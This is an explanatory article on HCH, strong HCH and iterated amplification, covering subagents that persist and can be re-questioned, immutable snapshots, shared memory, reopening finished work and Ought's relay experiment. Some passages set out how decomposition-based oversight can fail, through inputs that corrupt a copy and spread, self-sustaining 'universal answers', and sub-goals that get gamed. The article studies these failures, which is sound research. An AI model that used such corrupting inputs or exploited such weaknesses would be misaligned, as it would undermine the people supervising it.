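# Strong HCH: subagents that persist and can be questioned over many turns

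## HCH with one-shot answers, and the training scheme built on it

HCH is a thought experiment about how much one person could work out with unlimited help from copies of herself. The person answers a question after consulting the copies, and each copy can consult further copies. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that is recursive like the process. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), described it in January 2016. He wanted to define precisely what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for, so that developers could train a machine to reach the same conclusions.

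In the basic version, weak HCH, each copy answers one question and does not persist. Strong HCH is a variant in which the human can return to a copy and continue the conversation. Alex Zhu warns in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that most people use plain "HCH" for the weak form, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

### The definition

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in 2016) starts with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine returns exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on. Zhu describes an infinite tree of people in boxes who pass questions down and get answers back instantly. The same person is in every box, and H refers to her from here on.

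Nobody can build HCH because, as Rafael Harth notes in a comment on the post, there are not infinitely many copies of anyone, and time would have to stop for each person while the people below her worked. Christiano calls HCH an "inaccessible ideal" and defines versions that a developer could run. In one of them, a prediction algorithm P replaces the copies, and the system outputs P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting the system itself. This system can be no more capable than P, and Christiano was unsure whether it would be as capable.

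*Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that studied these ideas, gives a numerical example. A person has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that the person sees its answer at once. If every copy can delegate to 100 more copies, a tree with three levels of helpers contains 1,010,101 people, who do about 29 years of continuous thinking within the first person's 15 minutes.

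A reader called cousin_it asked Christiano how much such a tree could do with ten levels of people, each with ten queries and one day, which comes to about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that the tree could go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, which are short labels that stand for longer texts. He added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that the one day each person has is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

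### One small tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a small example in which H has to compute 351 × 5019. Her workspace is a visible record that holds the question, her sub-questions and their replies, and her own response. She asks three sub-questions, and a separate copy of H answers each one.

| Who | Question received | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
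| Second copy | What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| Third copy | What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? | 1,761,669 |
| H at the top | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,761,669 |

The first copy starts with an empty workspace. She does not know that anyone is multiplying by 351, and she could split her task again, into 3 × 5019 and a shift of two places. The third copy sees only the three numbers she has to add. If the second copy had dropped a zero and replied 25,095, the third would have had no reason to suspect a mistake and would have added it in. Only H at the top sees both the numbers and their purpose, so she would have to catch the error.

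Replies in this tree arrive instantly, as they do in HCH. Real workers take time to answer, and if H kept thinking while she waited, she would get more than her 15 minutes. Ought's preferred remedy is to give the workspace to a new person after every sub-question, who has the written notes but none of her predecessor's unwritten thoughts.

### How the questions come to an end

Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and so will the copy below. Vaniver, also a commenter, agreed that this ruins some strategies. If every copy passes the question on unchanged, the chain of copies is infinite and nobody does any work. H needs to answer what she can and split what she cannot answer into simpler parts. In Vaniver's example, H cannot prove a mathematical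 conjecture but sees that it would follow from three lemmas, so she sends each lemma to a copy. A copy who cannot prove her lemma looks for smaller ones, and this continues until some copy finds a lemma she can prove outright.

Kennaway then stated that, to prevent infinite descent, each sub-question must be smaller than the question it came from, in some well-ordered sense. If every question has a size of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and H consults copies only about questions of smaller size, a chain that begins at size *n* has at most *n* further links. H answers questions of size 0 without consulting copies. Those answers determine what she will say at size 1, which determines what she will say at size 2, and so on. H's own behaviour therefore determines every answer in the tree, provided she always responds in the same way to the same workspace.

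Ought gives each workspace a budget of calls to H so that the process always ends, though it may end before anyone has found a good answer. When H asks a sub-question, she decides how much of her budget to give the copy who answers it, and the copy returns any unspent calls. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget is unbounded.

If the chain of sub-questions need not end, the definition of HCH can fail to pick out a single process. Let *T* be a complete table of questions and answers, and let *F*(*T*) be the table of answers H would give if she could look up her sub-questions in *T*. HCH is a fixed point of *F*, meaning a table for which *F*(*T*) = *T*. If H responds to a question by asking the same question and repeating the reply, every possible answer to it satisfies this equation. If she instead asks the same yes-or-no question and reports the opposite of the reply, no answer satisfies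 it.

Cousin_it raised a more troubling case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into giving the same answer. Once in the table, it would sustain itself at every level. Christiano accepted the general point. When the queries are not well-founded, meaning that a chain of sub-questions can go on forever, a full description of H still leaves a class of solutions. He would not count on any method to find the good one unaided, so someone has to rule out the bad ones.

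### Iterated amplification

Even a finite tree can need a lot of people. If each person asks two sub-questions, the number of people roughly doubles with every level. Iterated amplification is a training scheme meant to get the results of a deep tree by running only shallow ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a loop between H and a machine-learning model, A.

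H receives a question and breaks it into sub-questions. Independent copies of A answer them, and H combines their replies into an answer of her own. This step, called amplification, makes H and the copies together a slower but better system than A. In the next step, distillation, a model trains on the amplified system's questions and answers until it can produce similar answers quickly by itself. That model becomes the new A, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the scheme as continually training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M.

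At first A answers at random, so H ignores it and answers easy questions without help. A learns to answer those. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and A learns to answer the harder questions too. After *n* rounds A should approximate a tree about *n* levels deep, although no round involved more than one level of splitting. According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), amplification raises ability by some amount *a*, distillation lowers it by *d*, and a round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*.

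*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's outline of the scheme, compares it with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, a slow search used the network to find better ones, and the network then trained on the search's choices. Iterated amplification needs H because, unlike Go, it has no rules that determine the winner, and its only standard for a good answer is how she divides questions and combines replies.

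Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in H's place. One problem asked where an element *x* ends up after *k* applications of a permutation σ, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 elements. The program halved the problem at each step. To find where eight applications take *x*, it asked where four take *x*, then where four more take the result. The chain ended at a single application, for which the program received the correct answer directly. On all five problems the model learned almost as fast as one trained on true answers, using about twice the computation per question. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 responses per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. The experiments don't test whether people can break down the messy problems the scheme is meant for, as Christiano and colleagues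 acknowledge.

The shortest-path problem includes a circular question. To find the first step on the route from *x* to *y*, the program asks for the first step on the route from *x* to *y*. A tree of copies would pass that question down forever. In training, the current model answers immediately, perhaps badly. The program compares that answer with another candidate, sometimes a random neighbour of *x*, and returns the one that seems closer to *y*. The next model learns from the improved answer. The circular question works here because the program can easily tell a better answer from a worse one, but a human with a harder question may have no such test.

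The trained model also does not contain the tree. It learns which answers follow which questions, and it may reach those answers in a very different way from H. Zhu says that people often misunderstand this, and that something like HCH appears only during amplification, while H or her stand-in is handing out sub-questions.

### Why short, separate steps seemed both possible and safe

The scheme works only if hard problems can be broken into small parts. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that they can, so that people who each contribute a little, with little context and no view of the whole, can jointly solve problems none of them could solve alone. In support of it, Zhu argues that a weak HCH can imitate one person who thinks for a very long time, since each copy of her can make some progress and pass her notes to the next. If it can imitate one such person, it can imitate a team of them,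 and then a company made of teams.

The difficulty is with knowledge that people build up slowly and cannot easily write down. Zhu thinks weak HCH alone would struggle to design a rocket if the person in it knew no calculus. Cousin_it's worry about the single day is the same. Notes can pass a theorem from one copy to the next, but it is much less clear that they can pass on the fluency that comes from months of exercises.

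The safety case begins with making the reasoning visible. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (a chapter of a later tutorial, not the project page of the same title) contrasts systems whose reasoning people supervise step by step with systems that people judge only by final results. A tree of short questions and answers records the steps in writing so that someone can check them.

Separate copies can also check one another. Suppose a task has 1,000 essential steps and H has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each. The chance that every step succeeds is about 37 per cent. If three copies take each step independently and the majority decides, that chance rises to about 99.7 per cent. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes this remedy but notes that some inputs may cause every copy to fail in the same way, in which case voting can't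 correct the error.

Short questions were meant to guard against inputs that could corrupt a copy. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders describes the fear that an input such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could turn one copy against the task, and that this copy would then corrupt others. If each copy sees very little, there is less room for such an input. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, which Saunders translates into roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. But a person who never sees a whole sentence cannot use her feel for the language to translate it, and Saunders doubts that a system under such limits would still learn to reason from humans. He thinks people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the machine would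 learn that.

Small steps have another weakness, which limiting length doesn't fix. Zhu imagines an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes more views as a sub-goal, and another group, who know nothing about revenue, triple-count the views, even though both groups have done what they were told. As of October 2026, researchers still count decomposition among the ways to supervise strong AI systems, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that all such methods ultimately depend on a human whose judgement can fail.

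### When a copy misunderstands

Weak HCH gives that human little to work with when a reply looks wrong. Suppose the second copy in the multiplication misread the sign, added instead, and returned 5,069 for 50 × 5019. H sees that the number is far too small, but she can't ask the copy how it got it, because the workspace "effectively terminates", as Ought puts it, once the response is in. She can only send a new question to a new copy, who has never seen the old workspace. If she suspects that her wording caused the error, she has to guess which part of it did and write a better question from scratch.

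This hardly matters for one multiplication. But thousands of copies may work on a lemma in Vaniver's conjecture, and if one near the top misreads a definition, H must rerun the whole branch, including the parts that were right.

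## What it means to question the same subagent again

In strong HCH, H can go back to the copy who returned 5,069 and ask how she got it. The copy is a subagent who keeps her question, notes and reply after answering, so H can continue the conversation where it stopped. Christiano introduced the variant in the post *Strong HCH*, which Ought credits with the idea of a dialogue between H and her subagents. Later accounts agree that strong HCH lifts a restriction of the one-shot version, but disagree about which one.

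### Four definitions

The definition closest to Ought's account extends weak HCH by letting H hold a dialogue with a subagent and letting messages contain pointers to other agents. Suppose H has a question for a subagent Y and knows that another subagent, X, has already worked on part of it. H can include a pointer to X in her message, and Y can then ask X her own questions. Y can also reply to H with a pointer to a helper whose findings matter more than the question Y was answering.

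*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes strong HCH differently. In Zhu's version, people in boxes communicate directly with each other and read from and write to a shared external memory. He does not mention going back to someone who has already answered. His version carries some authority because Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his own views. Christiano had asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts and had no major disagreements with the final version, though he might have put many small points differently.

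Strong HCH can also be defined using IDs. When H consults a subtree, meaning a copy of H and everyone below that copy, H can note its ID and consult the same subtree later. Under this definition, pointers in messages are optional. The definition doesn't specify whether the ID refers to the subtree as it was when it answered or as it is now, after any further questions, which matters if H wants to undo a question.

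In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger lets questions and answers contain pointers to any amount of text, which can contain further pointers. He changes nothing else, so each copy still answers once and there is no dialogue. He uses this version to prove how hard a problem the process could solve, so his proofs rely on pointers and not on follow-up questions.

| Definition | Can H ask the same copy again? | Pointers in messages? | Shared writable memory? |
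|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and pointers | Yes | Yes, to texts and agents | No |
| Direct communication and memory (Zhu) | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Reusable IDs | Yes | Optional | No |
| Pointers only (Hubinger) | No | Yes, to texts | No |

From here on, strong HCH means HCH with dialogue and pointers. This includes the definition that uses IDs, and Hubinger's version is the special case in which H never questions the same subagent twice. Strong HCH doesn't include Zhu's shared memory here, because that conflicts with how Christiano built the dialogue.

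Christiano later called the strong version simply "HCH", which has added to the confusion. The original post defines only the one-shot process and refers readers to strong HCH in a single line. In the comments, Vaniver describes a tree in which messages normally pass only when a subagent starts and when it finishes. Donovan's *what does meta execution without indirection look like* describes one of Christiano's schemes as HCH plus two other ingredients, where Christiano's own description says "strong HCH". Donovan's wording is correct in Christiano's later usage, but a reader who knows only the one-shot definition would build the scheme from copies who last for only one reply.

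Both weak and strong HCH branch. Some readers have thought that only the strong version does, and that weak HCH is a single chain of people who each consult one other. But in the multiplication example, which was weak HCH, H consulted three copies about three sub-questions.

### The football-field dialogue

Ought separates creating an agent from sending it a message. H first gives the command "instantiate" and receives a pointer, @1, to a subagent who has not yet seen any message. The command only labels the state that all new copies of H start in. H then asks @1 about the size of a football field.

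| What H does | What H receives | What the subagent behind the new pointer remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Instantiates a subagent | @1 | Nothing |
| Asks @1 for the size of a football field | 4,351 square metres, and @2 | The first question and her reply |
| Asks @2, "What about a soccer field?" | 7,140 square metres, and @3 | Both questions and both replies |

The follow-up question makes sense only to someone who knows the first one. The subagent at @2 knows that "size" meant area and that she gave it in square metres. If H sent the same question to @1, the subagent there would have to guess what H wanted to know about soccer fields.

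The first answer is wrong. An American football field with its end zones is 360 feet by 160, or 5,351 square metres, so Ought's figure of 4,351 is exactly 1,000 too low. This is probably a typo, but in weak HCH, H cannot ask the subagent about this kind of error. In strong HCH she can ask @2 for the length and width. @2 had asked a helper for the length, and the reply, 109.1 metres, is still in @2's workspace. A field that long would need to be about 40 metres wide to cover 4,351 square metres, but the real width is nearly 49. H now knows that the length is about right and that the mistake is in the width or the multiplication.

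The general rule is short. Let *s* be the state of a subagent and *m* a message to her. Sending the message produces a reply *r* and a new state *s*′:

*D*(*s*, *m*) = (*r*, *s*′)

A new subagent starts in state *s*₀. In weak HCH, H can send messages only to *s*₀, and nobody keeps *s*′, the subagent's state after it replies. In strong HCH, she receives a pointer to *s*′ with the reply and can use any pointer she holds as often as she likes.

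The new state includes the subagent's own pointers. When H questions @2 again, that subagent can go back to the helper who supplied the length and ask whether the figure includes the end zones. A pointer to one subagent therefore lets H indirectly question the whole branch below it, although she sees only what that subagent chooses to report.

### Continuing, going back and branching

H continues a conversation by writing to the latest version of the subagent. In Ought's dialogue, she does this when she asks @2 about soccer, and would do it again by asking @3 about rugby. Each version keeps everything from earlier versions, including their mistakes. The subagent at @3 still believes that a football field covers 4,351 square metres, and will probably use that number if H asks how many football fields would fit into a park.

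H can also return to an earlier point in the conversation. If the soccer question was a distraction and she wants to go back to American football, she can write to @2, and the subagent who replies will never have heard of the soccer field. If she writes to @1 instead, the wrong figure is gone too, and she can reword her first question for a subagent with no earlier answer to defend. But @1 is a blank copy, so this is the same as starting again in weak HCH. The advantage of strong HCH is that H can return to a point after the subagent has done useful work but before the conversation went wrong.

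Branching means sending different follow-ups to the same version. H might ask @2 about soccer and, separately, ask @2 how she worked out the first figure. H gets two replies and two new versions of the subagent, neither of whom knows about the other conversation. This lets H test an answer. If H asks @2 to check the area by one method and, in a separate branch, by another, the second check cannot copy the first. But the checks are independent only from @2 onward. Both start from 4,351, and a subagent who misunderstood the question before that point will misunderstand it in every branch.

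None of these operations joins two branches into one subagent who remembers both. H has to combine the results herself or give the job to someone else. In Ought's example, H asks a new subagent to let @2 and @3 debate a question and to return a list of their arguments. The new subagent can put the question to each debater, pass one's argument to the other, and continue for several rounds. Every message in the debate produces new versions of the debaters, but H's pointers still refer to the subagents as they were before the debate. If she writes to @2 afterwards, that subagent will not know that a debate took place.

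Labels such as @2 apply only within one workspace. In Ought's picture of the subagent's side of the dialogue, @1 is H, who asks the first question, @2 is the subagent's helper, and @3 is H at a later stage, who asks the follow-up about soccer. The subagent thus has labels for her questioner as well as for her helpers. If she could write to her questioner's labels, she could ask H whether to answer in square metres or acres. But she would reach a snapshot of H, and the H waiting for the answer would not remember the exchange.

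A conversation could go on forever, so Christiano's implementation limits it with a budget that agents share out much as they do in Ought's one-shot tree. The first agent might start with 10⁹ operations, and looking at an object or sending a message uses one. A subagent who runs out has to reply immediately, but she can use the reply to ask for more and explain why she needs it. In strong HCH, H can then give a larger budget to the same subagent, who carries on from where she stopped, whereas in weak HCH, H would have to give it to a new copy, who would start from the beginning.

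### Why Christiano never overwrites a subagent

Going back and branching both require that the old version still exists. In meta-execution, the scheme in which Christiano implemented these operations, it always does, because each version is a snapshot that nobody can change. If H sends the question *q* to an agent A and gets the answer *a*, A stays exactly as she was, with no memory of the exchange. H receives a pointer to a new agent, A′, who remembers hearing *q* and replying *a*.

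The same rule applies to texts. If H sends a subagent a pointer to a list and asks her to sort it, she returns a pointer to a second list, and the original stays in its old order. Programmers call such objects immutable. A program can keep many versions of a large object without copying all of it, because the versions can share identical parts.

Christiano accepted that many other designs look equally good at first, since programs that overwrite their data can compute the same things, but he objected that H would not know when she should overwrite something. Programs have different rules for when their data can change. In one, a table may be scratch space that any part of the program can reuse, while in another it may hold figures that must stay fixed until a calculation ends. H would have to understand these rules before she started, and they would have to suit every task the tree might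 receive.

Suppose two subagents hold pointers to the same list of lengths in feet, and one of them needs the lengths in metres. If she overwrites the list with the converted values, the other subagent will add them up as if they were feet and get the wrong total, even though both did their own tasks sensibly. To prevent this, the first subagent would have to know that the second exists and what she is doing, which a person in a tree of short, separate tasks does not know. If lists are immutable, the conversion produces a new list and the original stays in feet.

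With immutable objects, H only has to follow a rule she already knows from ordinary conversation, which is to give an accurate and helpful reply to whoever asked. Ought defends the design on the same grounds and states the rule as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." What H should do would be less clear if a change in one place could affect work in a distant part of the tree without passing through the parent. Christiano knew of no other computational model with a comparably simple rule.

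Because snapshots are immutable, the reply to a message depends only on the message and the snapshot that receives it, provided H always behaves the same way in the same state. H can therefore run two branches in parallel or one after the other and get the same replies.

The drawback is that corrections do not spread. Suppose H has passed @2 to five other subagents before she notices that the area is wrong. She can continue the conversation and get a version of the subagent who knows the right area, but the five still hold the old pointer. H has to tell each of them, and if they have passed the pointer on, she may not know who else has it.

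### A notebook that everyone can write in

A shared writable memory would deal with that problem, because H could change the figure in one place. It would also help in the example where a person who knows no calculus has to design a rocket. Zhu suggests that knowledge could build up in the shared memory while the people act as workers in a larger system, like ants in a colony, though he says he is still somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

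Another argument for a shared memory is that it could reduce duplicated work. In the comments on Christiano's original post, Vaniver points out that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times because it is useful in many places. With a shared notebook, the first copy to prove the lemma could write it down, and the others could look it up.

Snapshots can avoid some of this duplication. If H expects several subagents to need a lemma, she can have one subagent prove it and give the others a pointer to the proof. For cases H has not foreseen, Ought suggests caching. The system stores each of H's responses with the workspace that prompted it, and reuses the response if an identical workspace comes up again. H would have given the same response anyway, so caching saves effort without letting one branch interfere with another. But the visible workspaces must match,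 so a copy of H who words the lemma differently has to prove it again.

Suppose a copy finds that the lemma in the notebook holds only for positive numbers and corrects the entry. Other branches have already used the old version, so their conclusions may no longer follow, and the copy who made the correction does not know which branches those are. A wrong entry is worse than a changed one because it can go straight to any copy who looks it up. In a tree, a false lemma reaches other branches only through the parent who received it, and the parent has a chance to notice the error. Text that corrupts whoever reads it can also spread through the notebook, and short questions were supposed to limit that danger.

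People handle these problems every day in shared documents, with edit histories and agreed rules about who may change what. The writers in HCH are also all copies of H, so each can guess better than a stranger what another would expect of an entry. Christiano's argument therefore shows that H would need conventions in advance, and that the safety of the whole tree would depend on how good they were, but it does not show that a shared memory must fail.

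H can get a growing memory without overwriting anything by including a pointer to the current notebook in each message. Each reply returns a pointer to a new version with additions. Ought uses this method for conversations with an outside user. The system receives a pointer to the transcript and a description of its current state, and must decide what to tell the user next and what its new state should be.

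For a sequence of subagents, this works almost as well as shared memory. But if H gives the same notebook to ten subagents at once, she gets back ten new notebooks, and somebody has to combine them. Combining them is at least an ordinary task that a parent asked for. It is unclear from Zhu's description whether he meant this kind of memory or one that copies can overwrite at any time.

### When the subagent is a person

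Christiano assumed that the agent was digital, so that the system could store and copy it freely. A person cannot return to the state she was in before she heard a question, and nobody can copy her and ask the copy a different one.

Ought has another kind of pointer, written &1, &2 and so on, for things that nobody can copy, such as an outside user or a computer whose state changes with every command. If H passes &1 to a helper, H loses access to it. If H sends a message to &1, that pointer is used up, and the reply comes with a new one, &2. A worker who persisted between H's questions would be like that user or computer. The worker would remember everything she had read and thought, but H could only continue the conversation, and could not go back to before a leading question was asked.

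Ought proposes using a subagent's written workspace in place of the worker's state of mind. Ought already replaces the worker after each sub-question, and it does the same for follow-ups, so each message to a subagent goes to a different worker, who reads the workspace and answers as if she had been there all along. One box for the question and another for the answer are no longer enough, so the workspace becomes one long record of messages received and actions taken. H can then go back and branch freely, since an old version of a text is easy to store.

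In the football-field dialogue, the worker who gets the follow-up about soccer reads the earlier question, the helper's answer of 109.1 metres and the reply of 4,351 square metres. She can tell from these that H wants an area and that her predecessor began by asking for the length, which is enough for her to find the area of a soccer field.

The new worker is in a much worse position if H asks why her predecessor included the end zones, because the record contains the length but no reason for choosing it. She can think of a plausible reason, and it may even be the right one, but H cannot easily tell that it is a reconstruction and not a memory. This matters a great deal because weak HCH did not let H ask a copy how she reached her answer. If every message goes to a new worker, H still cannot ask the person who did the work, because whoever replies has only the record of it.

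The new worker also lacks whatever her predecessor learned without writing it down. Someone who has spent 15 minutes on a proof often senses which approaches are hopeless, though she may not be able to say why. Her successor may try them all again. Two workers may also respond differently to the same workspace, so when H compares two branches from @2, the replies may differ because of the workers rather than the questions.

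Long conversations are also a problem, because each new worker has to read the record before she can add to it. If each earlier exchange takes one minute to read, the worker answering the tenth follow-up has five of her 15 minutes left to think. Ought wants the visible part of a workspace to stay below a fixed size, so older exchanges would have to be replaced by pointers. The worker would then have to judge which to open without knowing what they contain.

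Ought accepts the loss of unwritten thoughts and relies on the workspace to give the workers "roughly comparable mental states". It makes a similar assumption when it discusses a subagent who does not know which unit her parent wants. Instead of asking the parent, she could have a helper examine the record of the workspaces above her. Ought notes that this can replace communication only if people's unwritten thoughts matter little compared with what they have written down.

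The condition holds exactly for a computer program that rereads its whole transcript before each reply and keeps nothing else, so replacing the program with another copy loses nothing. A human worker can come closer to meeting it by writing more. The first worker could note that she counted the end zones and that she multiplied in her head. But writing notes uses some of her 15 minutes, and she has to write them before she knows what H will ask.

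## Editing a subagent's notes and reopening finished work

In a dialogue, H only adds messages to a subagent's record. Ought describes two other operations that change what the record already holds. Editing means overwriting or deleting part of a workspace. Reopening means keeping a workspace open after the reply has been sent, so that workers can return and improve the notes, the sub-questions or the reply.

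A system could allow editing notes without reopening finished work, or the reverse. H could rewrite her notes freely before replying and never reopen them, or she could return to a finished workspace and only add to it. Strong HCH includes neither operation, but both are compatible with snapshots as long as the system saves each edited version as a new snapshot and keeps the old one.

### Overwriting a note

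In Ought's example, a worker has to estimate how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. She has asked two sub-questions and received the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and a pointer to a list of five ways to approach the problem. She now wants a subagent to try all five. In an append-only workspace, where workers can add entries but not change them, the results go below the two earlier replies. In a workspace with registers, which are labelled slots, she chooses a slot for the results, and they replace anything already in it.

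| Slot | Before | After she sends the results to slot A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Volume of a dime: 0.34 cubic centimetres | Pointer to a list of five results |
| B | Pointer to a list of five approaches | Pointer to a list of five approaches |

Registers keep the workspace short, since a worker has only two slots to read even after a hundred steps. Ought also considers free text that workers could edit like any document, though the designers would then have to work out how sub-questions and their replies fit into it.

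The drawback is that the dime's volume is no longer in the notes. If two of the five approaches give very different totals, the next worker will have to ask for the volume again to check whether both used the same one.

### Why edits widen the gap between one worker and many

Ought concedes that edits make a series of workers less like one person who keeps working. That person would remember the 0.34 after overwriting it, and why she no longer needed it. Even with append-only notes, her replacement misses whatever she didn't write down, and edits also remove some of what she wrote.

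Two histories can also produce the same page. In one, a worker tried to estimate the number of dimes by weight, failed, and deleted the attempt. In the other, nobody thought of weighing them. A single person would act differently in the two cases, because in the first she would know not to try weighing again. A replacement who sees only the current page can't tell the cases apart.

Ought suggests that this may not matter, because designers could define H's job as spending 15 minutes on a single change to a workspace instead of trying to imitate one person who takes many actions in that time. There would then be no original worker for the others to resemble. But people who trust the tree because they trust one careful person to think for a long time would need another reason to trust it, since H would have to make good changes to pages she mostly didn't write.

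An edit by somebody else raises the harder question of whether the subagent will then do what she would have done if she had found the right value herself. If H changes a volume in her notes from 0.43 to 0.34 and lets her carry on, H is assuming that she will.

### Answers that stay open

In a one-shot tree, nobody can correct a reply after it has been returned. Ought's alternative is a persistent workspace tree. The system shows H a workspace and asks her to make one small improvement, or to pass if she sees none. It can do this any number of times for every workspace in the tree.

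A workspace can start with what Ought calls a "null answer", such as "I don't know" for the question of how many cars there are in the US. The next worker might replace that with a rough guess based on the population, and a later one might add a sub-question about cars per household. The tree therefore always contains an answer, though an early one may be useless.

When a worker changes a reply, the system passes the new reply to the parent workspace and marks the parent as stale, meaning someone needs to review it. Suppose the bathtub question has grown into five workspaces, and the worker who gave the dime's volume swapped two digits. The bathtub's capacity and the share of space that loose coins fill are round numbers chosen for illustration.

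| Workspace | Parent | Reply at first | Reply after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many dimes fill a bathtub? | None | 279,000 | 353,000 |
| How many dimes fit in a litre? | Bathtub question | 1,395 | 1,765 |
| What is the volume of a dime? | Litre question | 0.43 cm³ | 0.34 cm³ |
| What share of a container do loose coins fill? | Litre question | 60% | 60% |
| How many litres does a bathtub hold? | Bathtub question | 200 | 200 |

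The repair goes up the tree one level at a time:

1. A worker reopens the workspace about the dime and changes 0.43 to 0.34. The system marks the litre question as stale.
2. A worker reopens the litre question. Loose coins fill 600 of the 1,000 cubic centimetres in a litre, and 600 ÷ 0.34 is about 1,765, so she replaces 1,395. The system marks the bathtub question as stale.
3. A worker reopens the bathtub question, multiplies 1,765 by 200 and replaces 279,000 with 353,000. This workspace has no parent, so the repair is finished.

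The repair took three calls to H, and nobody had to reopen the other two workspaces. If the worker in the second step had found that her reply needed no change, the marking would have stopped there.

Stale marks also spread downwards. Suppose a worker notices that a bathtub can't be filled above its overflow drain, and changes the last question to ask how many litres it holds up to the drain. The system marks the workspace for that question as stale because the question has changed. If the new reply is 150 litres, the bathtub question becomes stale again, and its answer falls to about 265,000.

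The system keeps track of which workspace asked each question, so it can notify that workspace when the reply changes. With snapshots, by contrast, a correction doesn't reach the subagents who hold the old pointer. Corrections in this system also pass through each parent in turn, unlike a new entry in a shared notebook.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in AI agents that work on long tasks without such marks. An early slip, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, stays in the agent's working notes, and later steps rely on it. As the task gets longer, agents tend to make "patchy" local edits and don't recheck their assumptions. In the bathtub tree, that would mean correcting the dime's volume without updating the 279,000 at the top.

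### What to work on next, and who pays for it

In a one-shot tree, exactly one workspace at a time is waiting for H to act. In a persistent tree, she could usefully work on any of them, but she sees only one at a time, so an algorithm has to choose which one. Ought thinks that looping over all the workspaces may be enough if the only goal is to reach good answers eventually, but that the choice could make a big difference to efficiency.

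Suppose the system loops through the bathtub tree's five workspaces in the order of the table. After the worker corrects the dime's volume, the loop visits the next two workspaces and returns to the bathtub question, where the worker still sees 1,395 dimes per litre and passes. The right total appears only on the eighth call after the correction, whereas a system that went straight to stale workspaces would need two calls.

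Revisiting stale workspaces in an arbitrary order can still waste work. If workers correct the dime's volume and the bathtub's capacity at about the same time, the litre question and the bathtub question both become stale. A worker who takes the bathtub question first will multiply the new capacity by the old number of dimes per litre, and somebody will have to redo the calculation. Working from the bottom of the tree upwards avoids this.

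Budgets are harder to divide when no workspace is ever finished. Ought's best guess is that each sub-question should start with a small part of its parent's budget, which the parent's worker can increase later. If the bathtub question has 30 calls to H, its worker might give the litre question five, then add ten more once it is clear that the answer depends mostly on how coins pack together. The increase marks the litre question as stale, so that somebody will use the extra calls.

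Ought would use the same mechanism for conversations with an outside user. Each new message changes the tree's starting information, and the system would mark as stale only the workspaces that depended on that information. Ought compares this to self-adjusting computation, a technique in which a program updates its output after a small change in the input without rerunning everything.

Ought doesn't settle how much reopening finished work makes the tree more reliable. In each extra call, H could fix a mistake or introduce one. If a careless worker changed 0.34 back to 0.43, the error would spread up the tree through the stale marks as efficiently as the correction did.

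### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay experiment to test how well people can continue one another's work. The 103 players, all volunteer programmers, worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both mathematics and code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work (Goldhaber and Evans 2020, *solving math problems by relay*). The relay ended when a player computed the right answer.

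The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem started, while a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. Goldhaber and Evans think the relay was probably less efficient than solo work, but they made no rigorous comparison. The players were new to the format, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

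The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that remained at the end. Ten minutes was too little time to understand the problem and the program well enough to find the mistake. A programmer who had written the line would at least have remembered what she meant it to do.

One player said that some turns began with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and that reading could take up the whole ten-minute turn. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label their notes and cross out passages so their successors would know what to skip.

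The relay shows how much can get lost even when people can write whatever notes they like. It is weaker evidence about whether a reader would act as the writer would have, because the players were different people, not copies of one person. They also had an advantage over most workers in HCH, since every player could read the whole problem.

### Whether a language model notices altered text

Researchers can test the assumption behind H's edit directly in language models by changing what a model has written and letting it continue. A model that keeps nothing but its transcript will, apart from chance, continue it in the same way whoever wrote it. H's assumption therefore holds when the model could easily have written the edited text, but is in doubt when the model would hardly ever write it.

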